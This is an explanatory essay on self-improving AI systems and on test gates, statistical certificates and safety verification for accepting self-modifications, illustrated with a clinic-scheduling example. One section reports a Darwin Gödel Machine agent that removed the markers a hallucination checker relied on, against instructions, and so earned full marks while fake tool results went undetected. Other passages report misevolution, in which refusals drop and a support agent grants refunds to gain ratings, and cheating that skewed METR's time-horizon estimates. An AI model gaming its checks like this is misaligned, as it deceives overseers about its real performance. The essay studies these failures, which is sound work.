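Nobody proves in advance that a new model is an improvement. Nivel and colleagues reason that a system with limited time and incomplete knowledge cannot behave optimally, so people should expect only its "best effort". Unlike conventional real-time controllers, AERA also has no advance proof that every job will get its turn. It puts off or drops the jobs that seem least valuable at the time. Nivel and colleagues therefore restrict it to missions that don't need strict determinism, which would seem to rule out the ventilator.

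AERA can never rewrite the code that manages its motivations, because a rewrite might let it escape the constraints its designers imposed. This restriction is a simple substitute for a goal-preservation check, since there are no changes to that code to verify.

In the first experiment, AERA watched two people for about two and a half minutes while one asked the other to move coloured cubes and spheres. It could then take either role without errors. In the second, it watched about 20 hours of interviews about recycling, with a vocabulary of 100 words and no grammar supplied. Nivel and colleagues again report no mistakes. These results are impressive for 2013, but they test what AERA learned from watching people and provide little evidence of how a long series of self-modifications would affect it.

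### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same principle to programs built around language models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to such a program are beneficial. For example, whether an extra tool for searching code helps depends on the task and on how the language model was trained. They therefore test each change on a benchmark, a set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring.

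The system improves a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. Changing one's own code is a coding task too, so they assume that an agent with a higher coding score will also be better at improving itself. The first agent is deliberately basic. It has one tool for running commands and another that can only view or overwrite entire files. Each round then goes as follows:

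1. **Archive.** The system stores all working agents produced so far, with their scores.
2. **Choice of parent.** It picks an agent at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working children.
3. **Proposal.** A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement.
4. **Code change.** The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
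5. **Benchmark.** The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200. (These are the numbers for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems.)
6. **Retention.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

In step 2, an agent with score α and n working children gets the weight

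1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. With four working children, its weight falls to 0.1. An agent that solves only 20% and has no children has a weight of about 0.05, so the system still picks it now and then.

A child does not have to beat its parent to stay in the archive. An agent's score only affects how often it becomes a parent and whether the designers select it at the end. They deliberately made this looser than an improvement check because a change that lowers the score today may make a later improvement possible. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents.

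The system also does not require a halting proof. Each run has a strict time limit, and the instructions for the model that proposes improvements include a request to avoid endless loops, which can leave the agent stuck. The system does not enforce this request, unlike the Linux kernel's verifier, which enforces a similar rule.

### What 80 rounds achieved

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The improvements were ordinary engineering. Agents learned to view part of a file, to replace a single passage, and to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best one.

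Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran three restricted versions as controls:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most informative about self-improvement. There, the agent that writes the changes never improves, yet the SWE-bench score still rises by 19 points, almost two thirds of the full system's 30. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from trying many changes and keeping a varied archive. Self-improvement in the strict sense may account for the other 11 points, but some of that difference could be luck, since it comes from single SWE-bench runs, which take about two weeks each. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard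 deviation of 2.3 points.

The Polyglot result also shows how scores from a search can overstate an agent's performance. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the whole benchmark, although the first agent did about equally well on both sets (14.0% and 14.2%). The gap probably arises because the search selects whichever agent does best on those 50 tasks, and part of that agent's score is due to chance.

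The gains carried over unevenly to other language models. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the model in the SWE-bench agent with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the first agent with the same model. But the agent from the Polyglot run improved on the first agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 points with two other models. They take both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the SWE-bench result is much more convincing.

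Only 51.3% of the agents produced by self-modification in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. The failures did little damage because the parent always stayed in the archive and the next round could start from another agent. The clinic's program deletes the old routine once the new one is in place, so it would not have kept working for many such rounds.

### A fault that vanished from the record

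Agents could change their own Python code, including their tools and how they used the language model. They could not change the model's weights, how the archive worked, or how the system chose parents. The system ran the benchmark from outside the agent. However, one sentence in the paper's ethics statement includes "evaluation harnesses", the software that runs the tests, in what agents were allowed to change. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper.

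Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran everything in sandboxes, monitored the code changes and used the archive to trace where each one came from. They found no sign of harmful behaviour. They suggest that future systems might include an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and stop it.

In another experiment, they tried to use the machine to fix a fault in the language model. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote that it had used a tool when it had not, for example that it had run the tests and all of them had passed. To detect this, the agent's code added special markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. The checking code was hidden from the agents, and each agent could score up to 2 points.

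One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by making the model somewhat less prone to inventing results. Another scored the full 2 points after only two changes in its line of descent. It removed the markers the checker relied on, even though its instructions told it to leave them alone, so the checker could no longer detect invented results and the model could go on producing them.

The agent had not changed the checker, but the checker relied on a record that the agent's own code produced, so in practice part of the evaluator was inside the system it judged. The clinic would have the same problem if it counted double bookings from a log that the planning routine wrote, because the easiest way for the routine to bring the count to zero would be to stop logging them.

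Hiding the checker's code from agents made this kind of cheating less common. Requiring a proof that each change was an improvement might not have prevented it, however. If the utility function had been the checker's score, deleting the markers would have been a provable improvement.

### What a good score leaves out

The Gödel machine's target theorem compares two whole futures, whereas a benchmark score measures how one version did on some tasks. In the clinic's example, the rewrite that earned an extra point a day but erased the proof searcher failed the target theorem, yet it would look one point better in a thirty-evening trial. So would the version that loosened the gate and let in a disastrous routine on day 50, because the trial would end on day 30.

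The Darwin Gödel Machine partly makes up for this. It rejects any child that can no longer edit code, since that child could not make further changes. It also keeps the old agents, so adopting a bad change doesn't end the search. But if a child can still edit code and has become worse at choosing or making improvements, the system cannot detect this unless the child's benchmark score also drops.

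A score also measures performance only in the situations the benchmark includes. If none of the thirty trial evenings falls in a flu epidemic, the clinic doesn't know how well the routine would work in one. A proof could cover the epidemic if the axioms described it correctly. But a trial can reveal facts that nobody put into the axioms. A Gödel machine whose axioms still listed the retired doctor would keep assigning patients to her, while a clinic that tried the timetable for one day would notice that nobody was treating them.

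### How poorly a score predicts the next generation

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) measured whether better coders are also better self-improvers. They studied the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which promotes the best-scoring agent to make the next change (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). For every agent in the search, they compared the score that guided the search with the best score that any of the agent's descendants achieved.

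A correlation of 1 would mean that the score predicted the descendants' success perfectly, and 0 that it had no predictive value. With agents weighted by the number of tests behind each score, the correlations were 0.285 for the Darwin machine and 0.444 for SICA on 60 SWE-bench tasks, and 0.383 and 0.274 on Polyglot. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in descendants' success that the scores account for, between about 8% and 20%. Even these shares may be too high, because the searches choose high-scoring agents as parents more often, and an agent with more descendants has more chances that one of them will do well.

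The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants. A clade's score is the number of tasks its members have passed divided by the number they have attempted. Suppose agents A and B have three children each, and every agent attempts 60 tasks. A passes 30 and its children pass 20 each, while B passes 24 and its children pass 33 each. A has the better individual score, but its clade has passed only 90 of 240 tasks (37.5%), compared with 123 (about 51%) for B's. The machine would usually choose B as the next parent, but it chooses partly at random so that clades with few tests still get a chance.

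This estimate predicted descendants' success much better, with weighted correlations of 0.778 on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.626 on Polyglot. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues left out the tests most closely connected with the result they were predicting. Without the weighting, though, the SWE-bench correlation was 0.512, not far above SICA's 0.444.

Better predictions should lead to better agents, but the evidence for this is weaker. With the same number of tests, the best agents from the Huxley machine, the Darwin machine and SICA solved 34 (56.7%), 32 (53.3%) and 30 (50.0%) of the 60 tasks, so the Huxley machine led the Darwin machine by two tasks. SICA also kept running into errors after less than half of its tests. The saving in computing time is more convincing. The Huxley machine used 517 processor hours and the Darwin machine used 1,231, though some of the saving comes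 from running more of the work in parallel.

A longer search used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people have checked, and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On related tasks that the search had never used, the resulting agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the initial agent. This gain was smaller, but it shows that the agent had learned more than the answers to its own test.

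Wang and colleagues also prove that a machine with exact knowledge of each clade's prospects could imitate a Gödel machine. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Only the final agent's performance counts, and nothing earned along the way.
- Trials are repeatable, so that neither earlier events nor the time of the test affects the expected result.
- Searching for proofs costs nothing.
- Each self-modification uses up exactly one unit of the budget.

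These assumptions remove much of what made Schmidhuber's problem difficult. His machine has a single life, earns rewards throughout it, and every calculation uses up some of its time. The clinic's program is in the same position because it serves patients every day and cannot repeat a day. The theorem also requires exact knowledge, but the Huxley machine has only an estimate based on past descendants. A new agent has no descendants, so its estimate depends entirely on its own tests.

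### Changing the judge

Later systems have changed how the search judges its candidates. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), a judge picks the better of two candidates, and the system calculates a ranking from all the wins so far, so the judge doesn't have to give consistent absolute scores. The same paper describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent gives early feedback on each task and evolves together with the coding agent. Part of the evaluator therefore changes along with what it evaluates, so the two could drift together. However, the full benchmark still follows the review and gives the designers a fixed point of comparison.

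AIDE², by contrast, keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). The experiment with the missing markers suggests that this is sensible but may not be enough, because the checker in that experiment was hidden too.

Reported scores have risen quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists a score of 78.3% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks for *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a successor of the Huxley machine. The two machines used different language models, so the difference of more than 20 points doesn't show how much the newer search method contributed.

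### When safety falls as performance rises

None of these coding benchmarks tests whether an agent refuses harmful requests, so a change that weakens its refusals can pass unnoticed. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such side effects, which they call misevolution. They studied agents that improve by retraining their language model, storing memories, creating or importing tools, or rearranging their workflow (the sequence of steps in which they use the model).

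For memory and workflow, they measured how often an agent refused to write harmful code and how often it produced working harmful code, before and after it had improved itself on ordinary programming tasks. They then added a warning to the agent's instructions:

| Change | Measure | Before | After | After with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
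| Workflow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory agent had only summarised strategies from three rounds of fixing software, and its weights were unchanged. The workflow agent had learned to make three attempts at each task and combine them into one answer. The combining step tended to choose the most detailed attempt, which was often the most dangerous one when the request was harmful.

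The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a very similar workflow, in which an agent makes several attempts and a model chooses among them. This similarity doesn't show that its agents became less safe, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw no harmful behaviour. But a coding benchmark would not have revealed a drop in refusals, so detecting one would have required a separate test.

Retraining had similar effects. Every model that Shao and colleagues examined became less safe after training on tasks it had generated itself, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual in two models they followed over 200 training steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before it trained on its own tasks.

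The decline was much more sudden in a simulated customer service agent with a memory. Its behaviour stayed stable for about 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. If the clinic had checked such an agent every month, a single incident the day after a check could have caused damage for four weeks before the next one.

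Not all of these experiments show a decline. In the tool tests, agents created or reused tools in an unsafe way in 65.5% of cases. Even the best model refused only 7.3% of outside software with hidden malicious code, though an explicit instruction to check for danger raised its refusals to 69.0%. These figures are worrying, but they measure how carelessly today's models handle tools, with no earlier version for comparison. Some of the memory tests also used histories that the researchers wrote to encourage a bad shortcut. These tests show that a misleading record can corrupt an agent, but not how often an agent would build up such a record by itself.

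A designer could add refusals to the benchmark, which would probably prevent the losses in the table, but the benchmark would still omit any property that nobody thought to measure.

### AI-led research and its measurements

The companies with the most advanced models now use them to help develop the next ones. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the research priorities.

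These arrangements are much looser than the closed loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which changes itself without a person approving each change. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a review for the research organisation RAND, write that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also find it unclear how much AI is speeding up research, because companies do not systematically report how much of the work is automated or how many improvements come from AI-generated ideas.

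Human supervision is also limited by what supervisors can see. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, and that an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. An agent that helps write its successor's tests would be especially well placed to do this.

The published figures depend on evaluators too. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads. If those models overcounted the work Claude leads, the 26% would be too high, and a later increase might come partly from a change in the models used for rating.

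METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an even clearer case. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. It estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not consider these figures robust.

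The model's behaviour is the same in all three cases, but the highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. If a test gate required a time horizon of 50 hours, the model would fail under one scoring rule and pass under the other two. More tests would make each estimate more precise, but would not settle how to count an attempt in which the model cheated.

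## Statistical certificates in place of proof

A useless change can pass a test by luck, even when everyone agrees on how to score the test. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors do not limit how often this happens. The Statistical Gödel Machine is a test gate that sets a limit through an error budget. It adopts a change only with a statistical certificate, meaning a test result that would be very unlikely if the change were not an improvement. In the September 2026 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues describe the procedure, prove its guarantees and test it.

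### One attempt, step by step

Suppose the clinic's program has written several new planning routines. It may try them out on old patient lists as often as it likes, but to adopt one it has to go through four steps:

1. It freezes the most promising candidate, along with the current routine, the scoring rule and the details of the test.
2. It reserves part of the error budget for this attempt and records this before it sees any results.
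3. It runs both routines on the same fresh patient lists and notes the difference in score on each list.
4. If the result meets the standard set in step 1, the candidate replaces the current routine. Otherwise, the current routine stays.

Attempt k can reserve αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)] of the total budget δ. Each share equals δ/k − δ/(k + 1), so the first K shares add up to δ − δ/(K + 1), which is always less than δ.

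A failed attempt still uses up its share of δ, and the program has to keep its count of attempts when it restarts. If δ were 5% and the program went back to attempt 1 every night, it would get a new 2.5% share each time, and the shares would add up to 100% after 40 nights.

### Why the errors stay within the budget

A false acceptance in attempt k requires that the candidate is no better than the current system (Hₖ) and that the gate adopts it anyway (Aₖ). Suppose each test is valid, meaning that if Hₖ is true, the gate adopts the candidate with probability at most αₖ, whatever happened in earlier attempts. Then the probability of Hₖ and Aₖ together is at most αₖ. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so

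P(any false acceptance) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

If no false acceptance occurs, every adopted change is a real improvement, so with an error budget of 5% there is at least a 95% chance that the system's utility never falls. Wu and colleagues do not claim that the statistics are new, since statisticians had already proposed similar rules for approving repeated updates to medical prediction software.

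The proof doesn't specify how to build a valid test. One of the paper's methods works like a series of bets. The clinic starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and stakes 20% of what it has on the candidate before each comparison. The money grows by 20% if the candidate scores a full point higher than the current routine, shrinks by 20% if it scores a full point lower, and stays the same after a tie. If the candidate is no better, these bets are fair at best, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The gate therefore adopts the candidate once the money reaches 1/αₖ.

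In the first attempt this means turning 1 unit into 40, which takes 21 wins in a row. In the tenth it means reaching 2,200, which takes 43. The clinic can check the total after every comparison and stop whenever it likes. An ordinary test with a fixed number of trials doesn't allow this, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes false acceptances more likely.

### What the bound assumes

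The utility function must stay the same throughout. If the clinic switches scoring rules halfway, each change to the routine may be an improvement under the rule in force at the time, but the final routine can still be worse than the original under both rules.

The sampling must also be valid. The program must choose its candidate before it draws the test lists, and those lists must come from the distribution the certificate covers. A certificate based on summer lists doesn't cover a flu epidemic. The clinic could instead draw at random, with replacement, from a fixed store of old lists, but the certificate then covers only the average over that store. The clinic may even draw lists that earlier attempts used, as long as each draw is new and random.

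The clinic must adopt exactly what it tested, because a certificate for one trained network doesn't show that the training method will produce another good one, and evidence about the method doesn't certify any particular network.

Finally, no candidate may change or bypass the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget. Schmidhuber's machine is less restricted, because it can rewrite its own gate if it proves that doing so is useful. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a similar restriction. An agent edits its own harness, which is the code, prompts and tools around a language model, but it cannot modify the parts that hold all the safeguards, including the check that limits its edits to the harness. To meet this condition, the clinic's program would first have to move its scoring rule out of the planning routine.

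### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a numerical task small enough for them to calculate the true utility of every option. The system had to approximate the areas under 36 curves and could divide each one into 8, 12, 16, 24, 32, 48 or 64 intervals. The utility of a setting was the share of the 36 areas that it got right within some tolerance. Each run started at 16 intervals and lasted 40 rounds, and each round proposed a nearby setting. A quick screening test compared the two settings on eight randomly drawn curves. These are the results of 2,000 runs at the looser tolerance:

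| Rule for adopting a change | Runs with a false acceptance | Final utility | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screening, then a separate 5% test for each candidate | None | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a certificate from a shared budget | None | 77.66% | 2,848 |

Certificates eliminated a very high error rate but required about 8.9 times as many comparisons as screening alone. Separate tests did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons, but they offer no guarantee for a whole run. If all 40 candidates were useless and each independent test had exactly a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one false acceptance would be about 87%. At the stricter tolerance, screening alone made no errors and reached the same final utility as the certificates with about a third as many comparisons.

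In simulations with randomly generated candidates, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs had a false acceptance with the shared budget, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% with separate tests. Nearly all of the errors the shared budget prevented were changes that had no effect, and it also blocked many improvements. In one setting with small gains, the system adopted 0.32 improvements per run with the shared budget and 1.30 with separate tests. A budget that counts a useless change as an error, just like a harmful one, can block many improvements for each harmful change it prevents.

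The most realistic experiment trained a neural network to sort photographs from ImageNet-100 into 100 categories. In each of two rounds, the system trained three copies of the current network further, each at a different learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights). It then tested the best copy against the current network on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images reserved for this test.

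In the first round, only the new network was right on 3,941 draws and only the old one on 954, a gain of 11.9 percentage points, so the system adopted the new network. In the second round, the candidate had scored 0.43 points higher on development images, but only the candidate was right on 401 draws and only the current network on 405, so the system kept the current network. On 12,804 other images, the refused candidate later scored 0.04 points higher than the current network. Refusing the candidate therefore lost almost no accuracy, but an ordinary 5% test would also have refused it. Two attempts show that the procedure can run on a real network, but they don't show how often it errs over hundreds of changes.

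The September version also no longer counts some earlier results as certified improvements. In one image classification example, the average gain over 30 paired training runs was 2.2 points, but one lower bound on the true gain was −66 points.

### How many trials a small gain needs

Thirty trials usually can't certify a small gain. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a test with a fixed number of paired trials, n, and scores between 0 and 1. If the true gain is μ and the clinic accepts a probability β of missing it, the test is large enough when

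n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

The two square roots come from two margins. To keep false acceptances rare, the measured average gain must exceed √(2 ln(1/αₖ)/n). The measured average may fall below the true gain μ by chance, but the probability that it does so by more than √(2 ln(1/β)/n) is at most β. The candidate therefore passes with probability at least 1 − β if μ exceeds the sum of the two margins, and solving for n gives the formula.

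Suppose the new routine fills one percentage point more of the clinic's slots (μ = 0.01), the budget is 5%, and the clinic wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain (β = 0.2).

| Attempt | Share of the budget | Paired trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | about 203,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | about 327,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | about 577,000 |

In attempt 1, the margins are about 0.6 and 0.4 points, which add up to the gain of one point. If every trial had to be a new evening, 203,000 trials would take the clinic more than 550 years. The clinic could simulate the evenings, but the certificate would then apply only to the simulator.

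The number of trials needed depends far more on the size of the gain than on the number of earlier attempts. On the first attempt, a gain of ten points needs about 2,000 trials, but a gain of a tenth of a point needs about 20 million. A system that has already found the big improvements therefore needs far more trials to certify the small ones that remain.

The formula gives a number of trials that is always enough, but other tests can need far fewer. In the second ImageNet-100 round, about 97% of the draws were ties. If the clinic's two routines gave equally good timetables that often, a test that uses only the trials that weren't ties would probably need a few thousand trials to detect a gain of one point. But there is a limit to how much a better test can help. For simulated trials with no ties, a gain of 0.1 and a cap of 512 trials, Wu and colleagues calculate that no valid test could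 detect the improvement more than about 14.6% of the time at the tenth attempt's error level. Their own test detected it 4.6% of the time.

### Whether improvement must eventually stop

If the budget shrinks but the tests don't grow, passing gets steadily harder. Wu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the system will eventually stop accepting changes. Suppose that in every attempt, no test result is more than C times as likely for the actual candidate as for one with no effect. If the gate would accept a candidate with no effect with probability at most αₖ in attempt k, it accepts the actual candidate with probability at most Cαₖ. The αₖ sum to at most δ, so the expected number of acceptances over all attempts is at most Cδ. Because this is finite, the probability of infinitely many acceptances is zero.

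The proposition doesn't give a useful stopping date. For tests with at most 512 wins or losses, C is 2⁵¹², so the bound is more than 10¹⁵² acceptances. The bound also applies only if C stays fixed. A clinic that can run longer tests in later attempts may be able to keep improving, since the number of trials in the formula grows only slowly with k.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about gates that sort changes into safe and unsafe. Bounded risk requires a finite sum of δₙ, the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n. Unbounded improvement requires an infinite sum of TPRₙ, the probability that it accepts a safe change at step n, so that the system never stops accepting safe changes.

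Scrivens assumes that the gate classifies each change by some measurements, that the distributions of these measurements stay the same, and that they overlap. Any measurements a safe change can produce, an unsafe one can produce too, and the two distributions must not differ too much. Under these assumptions,

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

where β is between 0 and 1. If δₙ falls in proportion to 1/n² and β is 0.75, TPRₙ can be at most a constant divided by n^1.5. These numbers have a finite sum, so the system eventually stops improving. More generally, Scrivens proves this whenever δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, provided that the difference between the distributions is small enough for that p.

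The theorem does not cover risks that fall more slowly but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln² n). With these, the best possible classifier may be able to satisfy both conditions, though progress would be slow. Scrivens gives an example of a million steps with risks that add up to 1, where measurements of safe and unsafe changes differ by one standard deviation. In this example, a classifier can accept at most about 87 safe changes on average.

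A statistical certificate can partly avoid this limit because the clinic collects new evidence about every candidate. Longer tests make good and bad candidates easier to tell apart, so the overlap shrinks. If the clinic caps the length of its tests, it loses this advantage.

### An exception for sound verifiers

A gate that accepts a change only with a correct proof of safety never accepts an unsafe one, so δₙ is zero at every step and the risk never accumulates. It will refuse some safe changes, as Rice's theorem suggests, but it can keep accepting others forever. For the same million steps, Scrivens puts a verifier's acceptances at about 500,000, which amounts to assuming that it can verify half of the changes.

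The simplest example in the paper starts from a setting known to be safe. Suppose patients currently wait at most 90 minutes and the limit is 120, which leaves a margin of 30. If a change of one unit in the program's settings can never add more than 10 minutes to the wait, every change of less than three units is safe, so the gate only has to measure the size of the change.

Proving the figure of 10 minutes is the hard part. Scrivens calculated such a bound mathematically for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the gate accepted 35.2% of safe changes. But the bound for GPT-2 was an estimate, so the guarantee holds only if the estimate is right.

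*Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) reports the companion experiments, in which none of the 18 classifiers met both conditions, including one that had classified its training data perfectly. The verifier succeeded, but its guarantee covers only a stated set of situations, and the language model was tested for safety on just ten prompts. The margin can also shrink with successive changes. A change that passes this verifier is safe in the stated sense but may not be an improvement, so the clinic would still need trials to find out whether the timetables got better.

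### Changes that let a system fit anything

A self-improving system may also lose the ability to learn from its data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, illustrate this with a learner that can increase its own complexity. Such a learner might use the distance patients live from a clinic to predict whether they will turn up, answering yes when a polynomial in the distance is positive and no when it is negative. A polynomial of degree d can match any pattern of answers for d + 1 patients at different distances. A polynomial of degree 29 can therefore match the records of 30 such patients even if they decided by tossing coins, so a perfect match is no evidence that the learner can predict whether other patients will turn up.

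If the system judges itself by how well it fits those records, raising the degree can repeatedly look like an improvement. Requiring a formal proof of each improvement doesn't prevent this. In the paper's model, the agent makes a change only if it can prove that the change will raise its utility on the available evidence, and such changes can still make a learnable task unlearnable.

The central theorem concerns all the predictors that the system could reach through its own rule for accepting changes. If there is a limit to how many cases these predictors can label in every possible way, then with enough data the system can get arbitrarily close to the performance of the best predictor it can reach, whatever the distribution of cases. Without such a limit, no guarantee holds for every distribution, though the system may still do well on the cases it actually meets. The theorem assumes that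 all the data come independently from one unchanging distribution.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin recommend that a system accept a change only if it does better on separate validation data by some margin and its complexity stays under a cap that depends on the amount of data. Certificates provide part of this protection, since a polynomial that has memorised 30 patients will probably fail on new ones. But they don't stop the system from repeatedly proposing overfitted candidates, and each rejection uses up part of the error budget.

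### Certificates for language-model agents

Two later frameworks apply certificates to agents that rewrite their harness while the language model stays fixed. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026), released in July, presents SEA, which builds one of its gates directly on the Statistical Gödel Machine. SEA gives attempt k a share of the budget proportional to 1/[k ln²(k + 1)]. By attempt 1,000, each test gets about six times as much as under Wu and colleagues' formula. This schedule is also one of the slowly falling ones that Scrivens's impossibility theorem doesn't cover.

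Adopting a change can alter the tasks on which the system is judged, which the original bound assumes won't happen. If the clinic's new routine offers only morning appointments, for instance, different patients will book. SEA tries to correct for this shift by estimating it and making its test stricter by that amount. Sengupta acknowledges that nobody has proved the combined method safe, and the correction depends on a number that the system can't reliably estimate while it runs. The gate also tolerates small losses, which Wu and colleagues warn can accumulate over many approvals, even if every decision is correct by its own standard.

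In Sengupta's experiments on 52 software tasks, the gate accepted no changes when it ran alone. That run still solved 36 tasks, compared with 29 for a control run with the same settings, so the difference of seven was apparently due to chance. The full system solved 34, but this gate was switched off because each round with it took about 90 minutes. The full system did better than its comparison on all five language models, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the result is not evidence that this gate works.

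*Safe Harness* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), since renamed *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, deals with changes that fix some tasks but break others. Its basic rule is that the gain on tasks the agent used to fail must outweigh the largest permitted change on the rest. Suppose the clinic's agent succeeds on 80% of requests, and the rule lets its success rate on those requests change by 5 percentage points on average. This could lower the overall success rate by 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, so the gain on previously failed requests must raise the overall rate by more than 4 points, plus an allowance for measurement error.

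Under this rule, no candidate can pass once the success rate is high enough. At 97%, for example, the possible loss is 0.97 × 5 = 4.85 points, but even a perfect agent could gain only 3. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second rule that subtracts only the losses measured for the candidate being tested. Improvements can pass this rule even at such high success rates, but certifying them takes more testing as the remaining gains shrink.

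They also measured how many good changes a careful gate refuses. Of 288 attempts to improve an agent that writes data analysis code, only two passed the gate. When they retested all valid candidates on other tasks, about a third of the 288 appeared to meet the target. These estimates were very uncertain, but further runs confirmed that one refused candidate was a real improvement. The original test had used only 48 tasks, too few to show that this candidate's gain was large enough.

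### What no certificate covers

These certificates all measure improvement on a chosen score, so none can show that the score is wrong. If the clinic counts kept appointments, a routine that splits long visits can earn a valid certificate, and more trials will only increase confidence in its apparent improvement.

A certificate issued under one scoring rule also doesn't authorise a new rule, so Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any change to the evaluator. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system that can edit its local evaluator, but only if that evaluator disagrees with a real-world one. The clinic could similarly let the program revise its scoring rule when the rule disagrees with the staff's own count of patients treated. This would help with unintended mistakes in the rule, but the program must not be able to influence the staff's count.

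A routine that causes rare disasters can pass because the certificates are about averages. Suppose a new routine fills an extra two percentage points of the slots but has a one in 100,000 chance each evening of wiping the patient list. Scores run from 0 to 1, so an evening with a wiped list scores 0, the same as one with an empty timetable. The wiped lists lower the average score by at most 0.00001, while the extra filled slots raise it by 0.02. In a test with 203,000 trials, the routine would probably wipe the list about twice and still pass.

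The clinic could widen the scale so that a wiped list counts as a thousand times worse than an empty timetable. But the number of trials depends on the gain as a share of the whole scale. For a gain of one percentage point, that share would be a thousand times smaller, and the first attempt would need about 203 billion trials instead of 203,000.

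## The arguments for and against requiring proof

The clinic could keep out a routine with a rare but disastrous fault by requiring a proof that the routine never writes to the patient list. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for such proofs in December 2008, in an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson that later appeared as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Yudkowsky wanted self-modifications to be "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic". He saw no other way to build a Friendly AI, his term for an AI whose goals are good for people. Such an AI would be slowed down by having to put off some improvements until it had verified its goals well enough. But he thought people could not "trust to luck and later correction" where a single mistake might be fatal.

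In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) suggested that an AI might produce the proofs itself by combining human-like insight with computer algorithms, since proving a computer chip correct had required both. The AI might then keep its goals stable through a large number of changes.

The case for requiring proof can be set out as four premises:

1. A self-improving system will make a great many changes.
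2. A system that earlier changes have already altered will judge the later ones.
3. Some harmful changes will pass the tests, and nobody will be able to undo the harm.
4. A proof would have caught those changes.

### Many changes and a changing judge

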